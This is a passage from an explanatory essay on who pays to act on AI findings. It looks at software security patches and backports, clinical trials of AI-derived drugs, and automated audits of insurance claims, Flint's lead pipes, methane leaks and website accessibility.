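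In Project Glasswing, Anthropic tries to send maintainers a suggested fix with each report, yet most of the reports have no known patch. This suggests that writing patches may not be the main obstacle, but Anthropic hasn't published how many reports came with a suggested fix or how good the fixes were.

Simple arithmetic may be the best support for Sistany's argument. A maintainer writes a patch once, but every user has to install it. If 10,000 organisations run the library and each spends one hour, at $100, testing and installing the new version, together they spend $1 million, about 950 times the cost of the fix in the example. Software that updates itself and services that run on the vendor's machines avoid most of this expense, but libraries built into other products do not.

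Users who don't install a patch save money but remain at risk. In an analysis by the cloud security company Orca Security, 46.2% of organisations were still exposed to Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a Java library, years after it became public. Some of them may have patched nearly all their machines, but a single unpatched machine can be enough for an attacker.

### Fixes that never reach older versions

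Many projects support several versions of their software because users can't all move to the newest one. A fix written for the newest code then has to be adapted to each older version, which developers call backporting. If the code has changed a lot between versions, the original patch won't work on the older one.

Sistany counts backporting among the tasks that aren't about generating code, which seems wrong because adapting a patch means writing code. He calls it a tractable problem that deserves more research. AI tools already do part of the work. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,234 cases and compared five tools. The best success rate was 85.2% when the patch applied without changes, but 24.0% when the tool had to add or remove statements to fit a different structure.

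In one of the hard cases, a Linux patch stored a new setting in a data structure that didn't exist in GrapheneOS, an Android-based phone operating system. The adapted patch had to pass the setting through a chain of four functions instead, and even the best tool failed. But the scoring may have rejected some patches that worked, because it compared most results with the developers' own version. Yang and colleagues also built tests that ran the patched code for 45 cases, and an AI agent called PortGPT succeeded in 80% of them.

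Sometimes nobody adapts the fix. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looks for flaws that maintainers have fixed in a project's main code but not in the latest version that users can download. In the podcast interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says his automated scans have found thousands of these gaps, but he doesn't say how many he has confirmed. The maintainers usually know they are fixing a vulnerability, and their notes often refer to the official advisory.

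Nisimi blames the way small projects work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so they have to do much of the backporting by hand, and a small team tends to spend its time on new features. Some teams set up a label meant to trigger backports automatically and then forget to use it. A fix that hasn't reached the released version can be worse for users than an undiscovered flaw, because anyone can read the fix in the project's public history and work out how to attack that version. Even users who have installed every available update remain exposed, with no reason to suspect it.

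### Why the hard flaws stay

Better repair tools shorten the backlog, but will probably strengthen the tendency to do cheap fixes first, because AI works best on flaws with a clear test and a small, local remedy. It helps least with design problems, such as a program that trusts data from another program when it shouldn't.

Suppose a company has 300 real flaws, of which 200 take five hours each to fix and 100 take thirty. After fixing all the simple ones, it could accurately report that it had fixed 67% of its known flaws, though it would have done only a quarter of the work.

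Hard flaws also take more work to fix the longer they wait. Sistany points out that before a release, a developer only has to change the code. After it, the same fix also needs backporting, a place in the release schedule and an upgrade by every customer, and each new version that contains the flaw adds to the work.

An expensive fix can protect against many flaws at once, a benefit that a count of flaws doesn't show. When Mozilla's engineers read the logs of their AI search, they saw the model repeatedly trying a route of attack that an earlier change to Firefox's design had closed. Pesoli and colleagues note that this one costly change had made a whole group of possible flaws useless to an attacker. They suggest using AI for this sort of systematic repair, where one analysis can lead to many improvements. It is much less clear that AI can safely make large design changes than that it can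 write small patches, and Le and colleagues' results give some reason for caution.

### Patches that break systems

Installing a patch immediately risks an outage, but testing it first leaves the organisation open to attack in the meantime. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, and two weeks of testing cut this chance to 0.2%. Testing avoids $9,000 of expected losses. If a successful attack would cost $2 million, testing first is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack during those two weeks is below 0.45%, or lower still once staff time is counted.

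AI probably strengthens the case for patching quickly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report which found that attackers now use AI to work out flaws from the patches that fix them. Attackers were already moving fast before that. Pesoli and colleagues quote VulnCheck's count of 884 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in 2025, 29% of which were attacked on or before the day their CVE record was published.

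Many people suspected that hurried patching caused a series of outages in November 2026, but the evidence clearly links only one of them to it. On 17 November the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, lost an internal network that carries classified messages. The agency cited scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after the government patched the PHP flaws found the month before.

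The other causes look different:

- Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer. Microsoft did not disclose the purpose of the fix, so it may or may not have been a security patch.
- US flights stopped for more than four hours on 13 November after the Federal Aviation Administration replaced a router and something went wrong, as Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, reports.
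- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments on 16 November.
- Apple blamed an internal update for problems with its App Store and music service on 17 November.

The government and the companies found no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Whittaker blames decades of neglected, ageing systems and too little money for the people who maintain them, and isn't sure outages have become more frequent.

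Hurried patching could still become a larger cause of outages. On the day the NSA's network failed, US authorities urged organisations to install another urgent patch, for a Java flaw that the security company Calif had found with the help of AI. Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly makes downtime more likely if the people doing it aren't careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). The neglected systems that Whittaker describes are probably the most exposed, because their owners often lack the staff to test a patch and can't easily undo one that fails. When such a system fails at a bank or an airline, customers bear some of the harm through late payments and missed flights.

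## Who pays to test the drug candidates that AI proposes?

Companies and their investors pay for most drug testing and hope to recover the money from the few drugs that succeed. Testing a candidate takes years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a maintainer can often fix a software flaw in a few hours. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), argues that as scientific ideas become almost free to generate, progress is limited mainly by the money, laboratories and volunteers needed to test them.

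### What each phase costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of a new drug is $2.6 billion, which the economists DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen published in 2016. They used confidential data from ten companies, which outsiders can't check. About $1.4 billion of the total is what the companies spent, including on drugs that failed. The rest is what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, so every delay makes a drug more expensive. Economists who worked from public accounts have arrived at totals closer to $1 billion.

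The table combines the 2016 study's average spending per drug, in 2013 dollars, with the FDA's figures for size, length and success. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces the FDA figures.

| Phase | Volunteers | Length | Drugs that move on | Average spending per drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | $25 million |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | $59 million |
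| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% | $255 million |

Costs are probably higher now. Tomašev and colleagues cite a long-run trend in which the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug doubled about every nine years. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that drug development in 2025 took as long as at any point in the past decade. Trials ran longer, partly because companies struggled to enrol patients, and the gaps between trials grew.

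### More candidates or better ones?

Suppose companies bring 100 candidates to human trials. Finding each one and testing it in the laboratory and in animals costs $50 million, roughly what the 2016 study implies. Each candidate that enters phase 1 costs another $25 million, phase 2 $60 million and phase 3 $250 million. The example uses FDA's success rates for phases 1 and 2. For phase 3 it uses 60%, close to the rate in the 2016 study, because FDA's figure is much lower than most industry estimates. It assumes FDA approves every drug that passes phase 3.

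Of the 100 candidates, 70 pass phase 1, about 23 pass phase 2 and about 14 become approved drugs. AI could change these numbers in several ways.

| Scenario | Candidates | Approved drugs | Total cost | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rates | 100 | 13.9 | $17.5 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Twice as many candidates | 200 | 27.7 | $35.0 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Discovery and laboratory work at half the cost | 100 | 13.9 | $15.0 billion | $1.08 billion |
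| Phase 2 success at 50% | 100 | 21.0 | $20.5 billion | $0.97 billion |

Doubling the number of candidates doubles both the total cost and the number of approved drugs, so each drug costs as much as before. Fourteen extra drugs might well be worth having, but someone would have to find another $17.5 billion and twice as many volunteers. Making discovery cheaper helps more, but even if the discovery and laboratory stage cost nothing, each approved drug would still cost $900 million to test.

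Better results in phase 2 reduce the cost of each approved drug because most of the waste occurs there. A candidate that fails in phase 2 has already cost $135 million. At a success rate of 33%, companies pay for about two such failures for every success, and at 50% they pay for one. They also need fewer candidates and volunteers for each approved drug at the higher rate. Total spending still rises because more drugs go on to phase 3. The saving per drug also depends on the additional drugs doing as well in phase 3 as the others, which they wouldn't if companies had lowered their standards for passing phase 2.

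Using the FDA's lower success rate for phase 3 would roughly double every cost per approved drug in the table, but the order of the scenarios would stay the same.

### How AI-derived drugs have done so far

AI-derived drugs pass phase 1 more often than other drugs, but they don't seem to do better in phase 2. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found a phase 1 success rate of 80% to 90% among molecules from biotech companies built around AI. The historical average is 40% to 65%, according to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies. In phase 2 the success rate for the AI molecules was about 40%, similar to the historical rate, but this was based on only about ten molecules.

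Newer data show the same pattern. Roland compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with programmes at similar companies that don't use AI. In the latest three-year window, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1, a much higher rate than the others, but they did no better than the others in phase 2. Too few have finished phase 3 to analyse. He warns that the group is small, and success rates across the industry haven't moved.

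This pattern makes sense given how companies have used AI. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the body tolerates a molecule, which depends on the molecule's properties. Phase 2 also tests whether the target, usually a protein that the drug blocks or activates, matters in the disease. Most of the programmes in Roland's data used AI to design a molecule for a target that researchers already knew. ProMarket argues that investors crowded into generating molecules, although this step never held drug development back, and that there is more to gain from choosing better targets, predicting which patients will respond and designing cheaper trials.

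AI-derived drugs are hard to count by phase because nobody has agreed how much of the work AI must do for a drug to qualify. IntuitionLabs quotes a 2024 count of 67 among 6,147 drugs in clinical development, about 1%. As of October 2026, the FDA had fully approved no AI-derived drug. The furthest along is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA is reviewing. The drugs in phase 3 include rentosertib, for lung fibrosis, and GB-0895, an asthma antibody. GB-0895's developer, Generate Biomedicines, says it optimized the antibody with AI and is testing it in two trials of 786 people each.

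One company's pipeline gives an idea of how quickly the number of drug candidates shrinks during development. Insilico Medicine, which developed rentosertib, has nominated 31 candidates. Regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials, eight are in phase 1 and one has reached phase 3 (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

Other AI-derived drugs have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that never got past an early trial. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger, which makes molecule-design software, stopped testing a drug called SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients. Trial budgets do not include this harm to volunteers.

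### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the better test of what AI can do, because Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. The drug blocks TNIK, a protein that few researchers had considered as a target for this disease.

In the phase 2a trial, Insilico assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, mainly to check safety. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could shift the average a lot.

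A phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, mainly by measuring the yearly rate of decline in lung capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy. Doctors gave the first patient the drug in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Insilico says it picks a candidate within 12 to 18 months, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. AI may therefore have saved one to three years at the start, but this trial alone will take about three years.

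A larger trial in the same disease gives some reason for caution. Bristol Myers Squibb tested its drug admilparant in about 1,255 adults for a year. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lower dose slowed the decline in lung capacity, but the higher dose had no statistically significant effect. Insilico's trial is a quarter of that size, which makes it cheaper but less able to detect a modest benefit. Regulators outside China may also ask for a trial in their own patients, which somebody would have to pay for.

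### Zasocitinib, and how much AI had to do with it

The evidence that zasocitinib works is much stronger. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, an existing pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. Stein Gold, who led that trial, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu. The Japanese company Takeda, which owns the drug, ran trials with nearly 3,000 patients in all. An FDA decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

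People disagree about how much credit AI deserves for the drug. BioSpace, a trade news site, calls it "designed with AI". Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI can massively increase the number of compounds researchers design and screen. Schrödinger (2024), which worked on the drug with the biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics, credits physics-based simulation, which calculates from physical laws how tightly a molecule should bind to its target. Machine learning, by contrast, finds patterns in data. Nimbus used both methods to assess more than 13,000 compounds and identified the drug in 2020. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call it the "first AI-approved drug".

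Tummino seems right. TYK2 was already a known target, and his reluctance carries some weight because Nimbus would gain from the label. An approval next March would be good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target. It wouldn't show that AI can choose the target, which is probably the source of the largest savings in the example.

### Who pays first, and who pays in the end

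Small companies often find the molecule, and larger ones pay for the late trials. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) describes Nimbus as "fundamentally a drug discovery company" that leaves late-stage trials to large pharmaceutical firms. Takeda bought zasocitinib from Nimbus in December 2022 for $4 billion. *Takeda's take two in TYK2?* (Osborne, 2022) puts the full price at $6 billion, including payments that depend on sales. The drug had already done well in phase 2 when Takeda bought it, and Takeda's shareholders took on the cost of phase 3.

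Untested candidates are worth much less than tested ones. In March 2026 Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, but only $115 million, about 4%, came upfront. Untested candidates may be worth less partly because the tools are spreading. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, says in pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect* that everybody now has access to the same algorithms. Some investors disagree, and in July 2026 they valued Chai Discovery, a two-year-old AI company, at $3.8 billion.

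Companies recover the cost of trials through patents. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and during that time nobody else may sell the molecule without permission. Trials use up part of those years, so the company charges high prices in the years that remain. Some analysts think zasocitinib could eventually bring in $5 billion a year if regulators also approve it for other diseases. Patients, insurers and taxpayers would pay that, and their money would also cover the drugs that failed.

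AI could weaken this arrangement, because US law allows only a human to be named as an inventor. If an AI system alone conceived a molecule, the company would have no human to name. The law firm Steptoe notes that a court could then find the patent invalid, and that nobody has yet ruled how much of the idea must come from a person. Even without a patent, US law would stop makers of generic copies from relying on the company's trial data for about five years after a new molecule is approved. That may be too short to recover the cost of a large trial, so investors may hesitate to fund one if the patent looks doubtful.

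Expected prices also influence which tests happen. Takeda chose not to test zasocitinib for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, although it saw a strong scientific reason to. According to Scrip's *R&D In The IRA Era*, one factor was how soon the drug would face price negotiations with Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Negotiated prices can apply to pills four years earlier than to biological drugs such as antibodies. Price wasn't the only reason, because Takeda was also behind Bristol Myers Squibb, which already had Sotyktu in phase 3 for lupus. Lower prices save taxpayers money today, but they also leave some patients without treatments that companies would otherwise have developed.

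In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid FDA about $4.7 million to apply for approval of a drug with new clinical data, less than 2% of average phase 3 spending. Such fees cover roughly two-thirds of FDA's work on human drugs, and taxpayers cover the rest. If AI doubled the number of drugs that reach FDA, fee income would rise too, so the agency wouldn't depend entirely on Congress to fund the extra reviews. Open source maintainers get no such payment when they receive more reports of software flaws.

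### Old drugs that no company gains from testing

Companies have little reason to test new uses for drugs whose patents have expired. Many manufacturers sell cheap generic copies, and doctors may prescribe them for uses the FDA hasn't approved. A company that proved a new use would pay for the whole trial but share the sales with its competitors.

Suppose a trial costs $20 million and shows that an old pill helps 100,000 patients a year. The pill costs $30 per patient per year, so total sales are $3 million a year. A manufacturer with a fifth of the market and a profit margin of 20% would earn $120,000 a year and take about 167 years to recover the cost of the trial. The health gains to patients might be worth far more than $20 million, but the company would receive none of that value as income.

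AI makes this gap more visible because it can rank the possible uses cheaply. Every Cure, a US non-profit, uses an AI system to score thousands of approved drugs against thousands of diseases, which gives tens of millions of pairs. One of its founders, the physician David Fajgenbaum, has Castleman disease, a rare and often fatal immune disorder. He has been in remission for years on sirolimus, an old transplant drug that he chose after studying his own blood samples.

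American taxpayers pay for much of Every Cure's ranking of drug-disease pairs. In February 2024 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a government agency that funds ambitious medical research, awarded Every Cure $48.3 million over three years. Donors added more than $60 million in 2025 through the Audacious Project, a fund run by the conference organisation TED. The federal award is less than companies spend on average to take one new drug through phase 2. Old drugs cost less to test because doctors already know much about their side effects, but this money can still pay for trials of only a few of the best-ranked pairs.

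In one early case, the method ranked adalimumab, a long-established arthritis drug, as its top prediction for a man with Castleman disease who had run out of options. He went into remission after taking it, but one patient's remission can't show that the drug works, since he might have improved for some other reason. Testing the drug would require a trial, and recruiting enough patients would be slow because Castleman disease is so rare.

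Publicly funded trials can produce valuable results. The Indian government funded a trial of about 1,600 women in which surgeons injected lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic, around some patients' breast tumours just before removing them. After five years, 90.1% of those who received the injection were alive, compared with 86.4% of the others. Companies had little reason to pay for the trial because lidocaine is so cheap.

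Governments can instead give a company exclusive rights to sell an old drug in return for testing it, but then patients pay. People had used colchicine against gout for centuries when URL Pharma ran new trials of it. The FDA approved the company's version in 2009 and granted it several years of exclusivity. The price of a pill rose from about nine cents to almost five dollars, and most of those who paid the higher price had already been getting the drug cheaply.

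### Cheaper trials, public networks and purchase commitments

Cheaper trials would reduce the bill whoever pays it. In the example above, halving the cost of phase 3 would save about $210 million per approved drug, which is more than halving the cost of discovery would save. To cut trial costs, researchers could record fewer measurements, take results from ordinary medical records and use AI to find suitable patients. Tomašev and colleagues agree that AI could help with recruitment but doubt that it can overcome people's distrust of trials or their distance from the hospitals that run them. They add that AI may make recruitment harder, because more personalized treatments split patients into smaller groups. Simpler trials may also miss side effects, which is a serious concern for a new molecule but less so for a drug that millions of people have already taken.

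Public trial networks could test the drugs that companies ignore. The RECOVERY trial did this in British hospitals during the Covid pandemic, using public research money. About three months after it began, it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut the death rate among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. It was this fast because the pandemic had filled hospitals with people who had the same illness, and the researchers only had to count deaths within 28 days. A network for slow or rare diseases would take much longer to get answers. Somebody would also have to pay its staff in quiet years, and other countries could use the results without contributing.

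With a purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a future product if it meets an agreed standard. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion in this way for pneumonia vaccines for poor countries. Companies pay for the trials and lose that money if the product fails, so taxpayers don't pay for failures. But the buyer has to set the price before knowing what the product is worth. If the price is too low, no company will take part, and if it's too high, the public overpays.

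For old generic drugs, an ordinary purchase commitment would pay the manufacturers, who may have had no part in the trial. A health service or insurer could instead promise a reward to whoever runs a successful trial. A non-profit such as Every Cure would still need to borrow the money for the trial, and the lender would lose it if the drug didn't work.

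## Who pays to correct the problems that AI audits find?

Audits, in the wide sense used here, check whether accounts, equipment or services are as they should be. Software can now do much of the searching, although some of it follows fixed rules and isn't AI in any strong sense. Drug companies test candidates because they hope to sell the ones that work, but an audit finding rarely gives its recipient anything to sell. Somebody has to repay money, dig up a pipe, mend a leak or rewrite a website, often for someone else's benefit.

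### Accounts and health insurance claims

Auditors have traditionally tested a sample of a company's transactions, because nobody could check them all by hand. Newer software scores every entry and picks out the unusual ones, such as two invoices for the same amount on the same day.

Wrong entries are rare, so even accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company makes a million payments a year and 1,000 of them are wrong. Software that catches 90% of the wrong payments and mistakenly flags 1% of the correct ones will produce 10,890 alerts, of which 900 are real errors. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check at $100 an hour, each real error costs about $300 to find. The company pays for this through the auditor's fee and the hours its staff spend looking for invoices. It may recover some of the money from suppliers it has overpaid.

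Health insurers use similar software to review claims, but they can act on a finding by not paying. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system had picked out the claims by comparing diagnoses with approved treatments.

It's hard to know how many refusals are right, because few people challenge them. In 2023 the private insurers that cover many older Americans under Medicare refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, a US health research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those. So about one refusal in ten turned out to be at least partly wrong. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate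 among the other refusals is probably lower than 82%, but nobody has checked them. KFF's figures don't separate decisions made with software from the rest.

Medicare pays outside contractors a share of the overpayments they recover from hospitals. If a hospital appeals and wins, the contractor must return its fee, but the hospital still has to pay the staff and lawyers who argued the case. The law sets a 90-day deadline for decisions at the hearing stage, but the backlog of Medicare appeals grew to more than 800,000. In 2018 a federal court ordered the government to clear the backlog within four years.

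A false alarm can do much more harm to a person than to a hospital, which has more money. Between 2013 and 2015 Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of benefit fraud. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, so someone who had received $5,000 could owe $25,000. It took money from wages and tax refunds. Officials later reviewed about 22,000 accusations that the system had made without human involvement and found 93% of them wrong. The state repaid about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to a further $20 million settlement, but by then some of the people it had accused had gone bankrupt.

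### Lead water pipes

Flint, Michigan, had to replace many of its service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the water system, after lead got into its drinking water. The city's records were poor, and digging to check a pipe's material was expensive. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that predicted which homes had hazardous pipes and updated its predictions as new data came in.

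In 2017 the city inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of about 70%, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020). BlueConduit, which sells the model, puts the rate for 2016 and 2017 at about 80%. Neither figure shows how many lead pipes lay under homes that the model had ranked as unlikely to have them.

Water Online (2019) reports that the city then gave the engineering firm AECOM a $5 million contract to speed up the work. AECOM dropped the model and chose homes by other criteria. During 2018 the hit rate fell below 20%, and the city projected that it would spend more than $20 million on digging up pipes and reburying them. If an exploratory dig costs $3,000, finding one bad pipe costs about $4,300 at a hit rate of 70% and $15,000 at 20%. The rate would have fallen somewhat anyway because crews had already visited many of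 the homes most likely to have bad pipes, but the change of method probably explains much of the drop. The city later went back to the model.

Crews in Flint replaced nearly every bad pipe they found, because a court settlement required it and state and federal governments had set aside more than $125 million. Federal funds paid to replace 10,529 lead or galvanized steel lines and to repair the ground afterwards, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025). Some lead pipes remained because the settlement left out vacant homes and let owners refuse (Inside Climate News, *Flint Completes Required Lead Pipe Replacements*). In August 2026 the state marked the end of lead pipe replacement in the city, with some restoration work still to do (State of Michigan, 2026).

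Other US cities must also replace their lead pipes, but without the emergency money Flint received. A 2024 federal rule requires water utilities to replace nearly all lead service lines by 2037 and lowers the lead level at which they must take action from 15 to 10 parts per billion, according to CDM Smith's *Challenges to the LCRI*. The EPA estimated that the 2020 version would have required them to replace only about 5% of the lines, according to NRDC's *American Water Works Association v. EPA (Lead and Copper Rule Improvements)*. NRDC, an environmental group, has gone to court to defend the new rule.

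The EPA's rule requiring utilities to replace lead pipes within ten years doesn't settle who pays for the part of the pipe on private land. Depending on the city, the money comes from water bills, the homeowner or public funds. A 2021 federal law provided $15 billion over five years for replacing lead pipes, partly as loans that a utility's customers repay. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, argues that they can't be made to replace pipes they don't own. In February 2026 the EPA answered that utilities have enough control over the whole pipe to be required to replace it, as Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) reports. The association also says there aren't enough workers to meet the deadline. The EPA, citing data from dozens of utilities, thinks the vast majority of utilities can meet it. A federal appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026, and the rule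 stays in force while the case is pending, according to Kutzing and McProud, consultants at CDM Smith.

Nobody is sure how much it would cost to replace the country's lead pipes. The EPA recently cut its estimate of their number from nine million to four million after utilities submitted their inventories, and NRDC doubts the new figure. At an assumed $10,000 per pipe, the difference is $50 billion. Better predictions could narrow that range cheaply, but they wouldn't lower the cost of replacing each confirmed lead pipe.

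### Methane leaks

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which searches satellite images for large plumes of methane, a greenhouse gas that causes about a third of current warming. When it finds one, it alerts the government and, where it can, the company responsible.

*Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one AI model, tested on sites that were not in its training data, caught 78% of methane plumes and wrongly flagged 8% of the images without one. Most of its detections would still be false alarms, because plumes are rare. Only 1,813 of the 43,529 images in the full test showed a plume, so at about these rates the model would flag some 1,430 real plumes and 3,340 false ones. Analysts check every detection before UNEP sends an alert, so UNEP pays for the work of ruling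 out false alarms, and oil companies don't. The model still makes the job possible for a team of five, because finding 500 plumes by hand would mean searching 22 times as many images. It is much weaker on smaller leaks, and found only five of 13 test releases of between 0.75 and two tonnes an hour.

Few methane alerts lead to a repair. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) reports that governments and companies had answered only 1% of alerts by late 2024 and just over 12% a year later. Some of that rise may come from a change in counting, since UNEP began grouping plumes by source in 2025. UNEP (2026) put the rate at 13% in June. An answer means only that someone investigated and sent back information. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reports that UNEP had confirmed fixes at 46 major sources in 13 countries by November. The 2025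 figures imply that roughly 1,000 sources had alerts and 19 had newly documented fixes, or about 2%, although operators may have stopped other leaks without telling UNEP.

The operators that do answer mostly describe ordinary breakdowns. In Libya, strong wind blew out a flare, the flame that burns off waste gas, and the operator needed safety clearance before relighting it. In Turkmenistan, a worn pipeline leaked. An Iraqi operator blamed logistical and operational problems for its delay in repairing another leaking pipeline. Some problems are expensive to fix. Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, is studying an infrastructure upgrade to stop one persistent source. In Iraq, a flare keeps going out because its stack is damaged, and the operator relights it after each alert to limit emissions while it works on replacing the equipment. Other operators lack detection equipment. The owners of the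 900 or so sources without a reply may have worse reasons. UNEP can't always identify the owner, because no complete and current global register exists.

Governments and foundations, including the European Commission, Germany, Japan and the Bezos Earth Fund, pay for the observatory that issues the alerts, but operators pay for the repairs. In *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*, the International Energy Agency estimates that companies could avoid more than 35 million tonnes of fossil fuel methane emissions a year at no net cost, because at average 2025 prices the captured gas would be worth more than the equipment.

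Yet companies often leave such leaks unrepaired. A gas disposal site at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria had leaked since at least 1999, recently at about 27,500 tonnes a year. That gas would be worth about $4 million a year at $3 per million British thermal units. This figure may overstate what the operator stood to gain from a repair, since gas is worth nothing to an operator without a pipeline to carry it to a buyer. The leak stopped in October 2024, after UNEP had sent repeated alerts and trained local officials. The alerts seem to have helped bring about a repair that the value of the gas had not.

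National response rates to methane alerts suggest that authority matters more than equipment. Argentina's provinces own their natural resources, and the provincial officials who receive alerts have answered all of them. In one case, an inspection contradicted the operator's first account. Yemen's national oil company has no methane detectors, but it also investigates every alert and has shut down fields when repairs failed. The campaign group Earthworks puts the US response rate at about 2%. American companies may repair leaks without reporting to the UN, but a lack of equipment is unlikely to explain the low rate.

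The IEA's voluntary guidance, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, recommends that governments finish the whole process within 30 days for the most urgent leaks and 90 days for the least urgent. It also advises them to give officials the legal power to make operators reply and repair. The US, however, may end its Super Emitter Program, under which approved outsiders report large leaks and operators have to investigate. The EPA announced in October 2026 that it would propose doing so, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*.

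### Websites that disabled people cannot use

Automated scans look for barriers such as form fields without labels or images without the text descriptions that blind people's screen-reading software needs. WebAIM, a group at Utah State University, scans the home pages of a million popular websites every year. In 2025 it found failures on 94.8% of them, with an average of 51 per page.

Most of the problems these scans flag are real, but the scans miss many others. When the British government's digital service built a page with 142 deliberate barriers, the best of ten tools found about 40% of them, and all ten together missed 29%. A simple scan can detect whether an image has a description but not whether the description is wrong.

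Site owners have made little use of these findings, although most of the scanning tools are free. WebAIM's failure rate fell only three points between 2019 and 2025, from 97.8% to 94.8%. The Americans with Disabilities Act has long applied to many businesses and is usually enforced through private lawsuits. A law firm can scan thousands of sites for barriers and then look for a client affected by them. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw counted about 2,450 such cases in federal courts in 2024, so most owners of faulty sites run little risk of being sued.

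An owner who is sued can pay far more than the repair costs. Federal law gives a successful plaintiff an order to fix the site and legal fees but no damages, while California adds at least $4,000 per violation. Suppose a small shop pays $10,000 to settle, $5,000 to its own lawyer and $5,000 to repair its site. Three-quarters of its spending goes to the dispute. Business groups object that many suits are filed to collect settlements. Disability advocates reply that the government brings few cases, so the law would have little effect without private suits. Both arguments seem right. Giving owners time to repair the site before they owe fees would reduce the waste, but it would also give them a reason to wait for a complaint.

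Some website owners buy software that promises to fix accessibility problems automatically. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission required one seller, accessiBe, to pay $1 million over its claims that an AI tool could make any website meet the accessibility standard.

Taxpayers pay to correct the problems that audits find at public bodies. In 2024 the US Justice Department told state and local governments to make their websites and apps accessible, and estimated the cost at more than $3 billion a year. The first deadline was originally set for April 2026. A public body can also comply by removing material instead of fixing it. In 2016 the department found that many of the free online lectures from the University of California, Berkeley, lacked proper captions. The university then withdrew more than 20,000 recordings from public view, which took the lectures away from the public without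 making them accessible to disabled people.

### Which findings lead to action?

| Case | Identified owner | Enforced legal duty | Fix pays for itself | Outsiders can verify | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance and benefit claims | Yes | Varies | Yes, for the payer | Rarely | Immediate, even when the finding is wrong |
| Lead pipes in Flint | Yes | Yes, by court settlement | No, public money paid | Yes, by digging | Nearly all the bad pipes found |
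| Methane leaks | Often unclear | In a few places | Sometimes | Yes, by satellite | 13% of alerts answered, fewer leaks fixed |
| Websites | Yes | Only if someone sues | Rarely | Yes, by scanning | Little change in six years |

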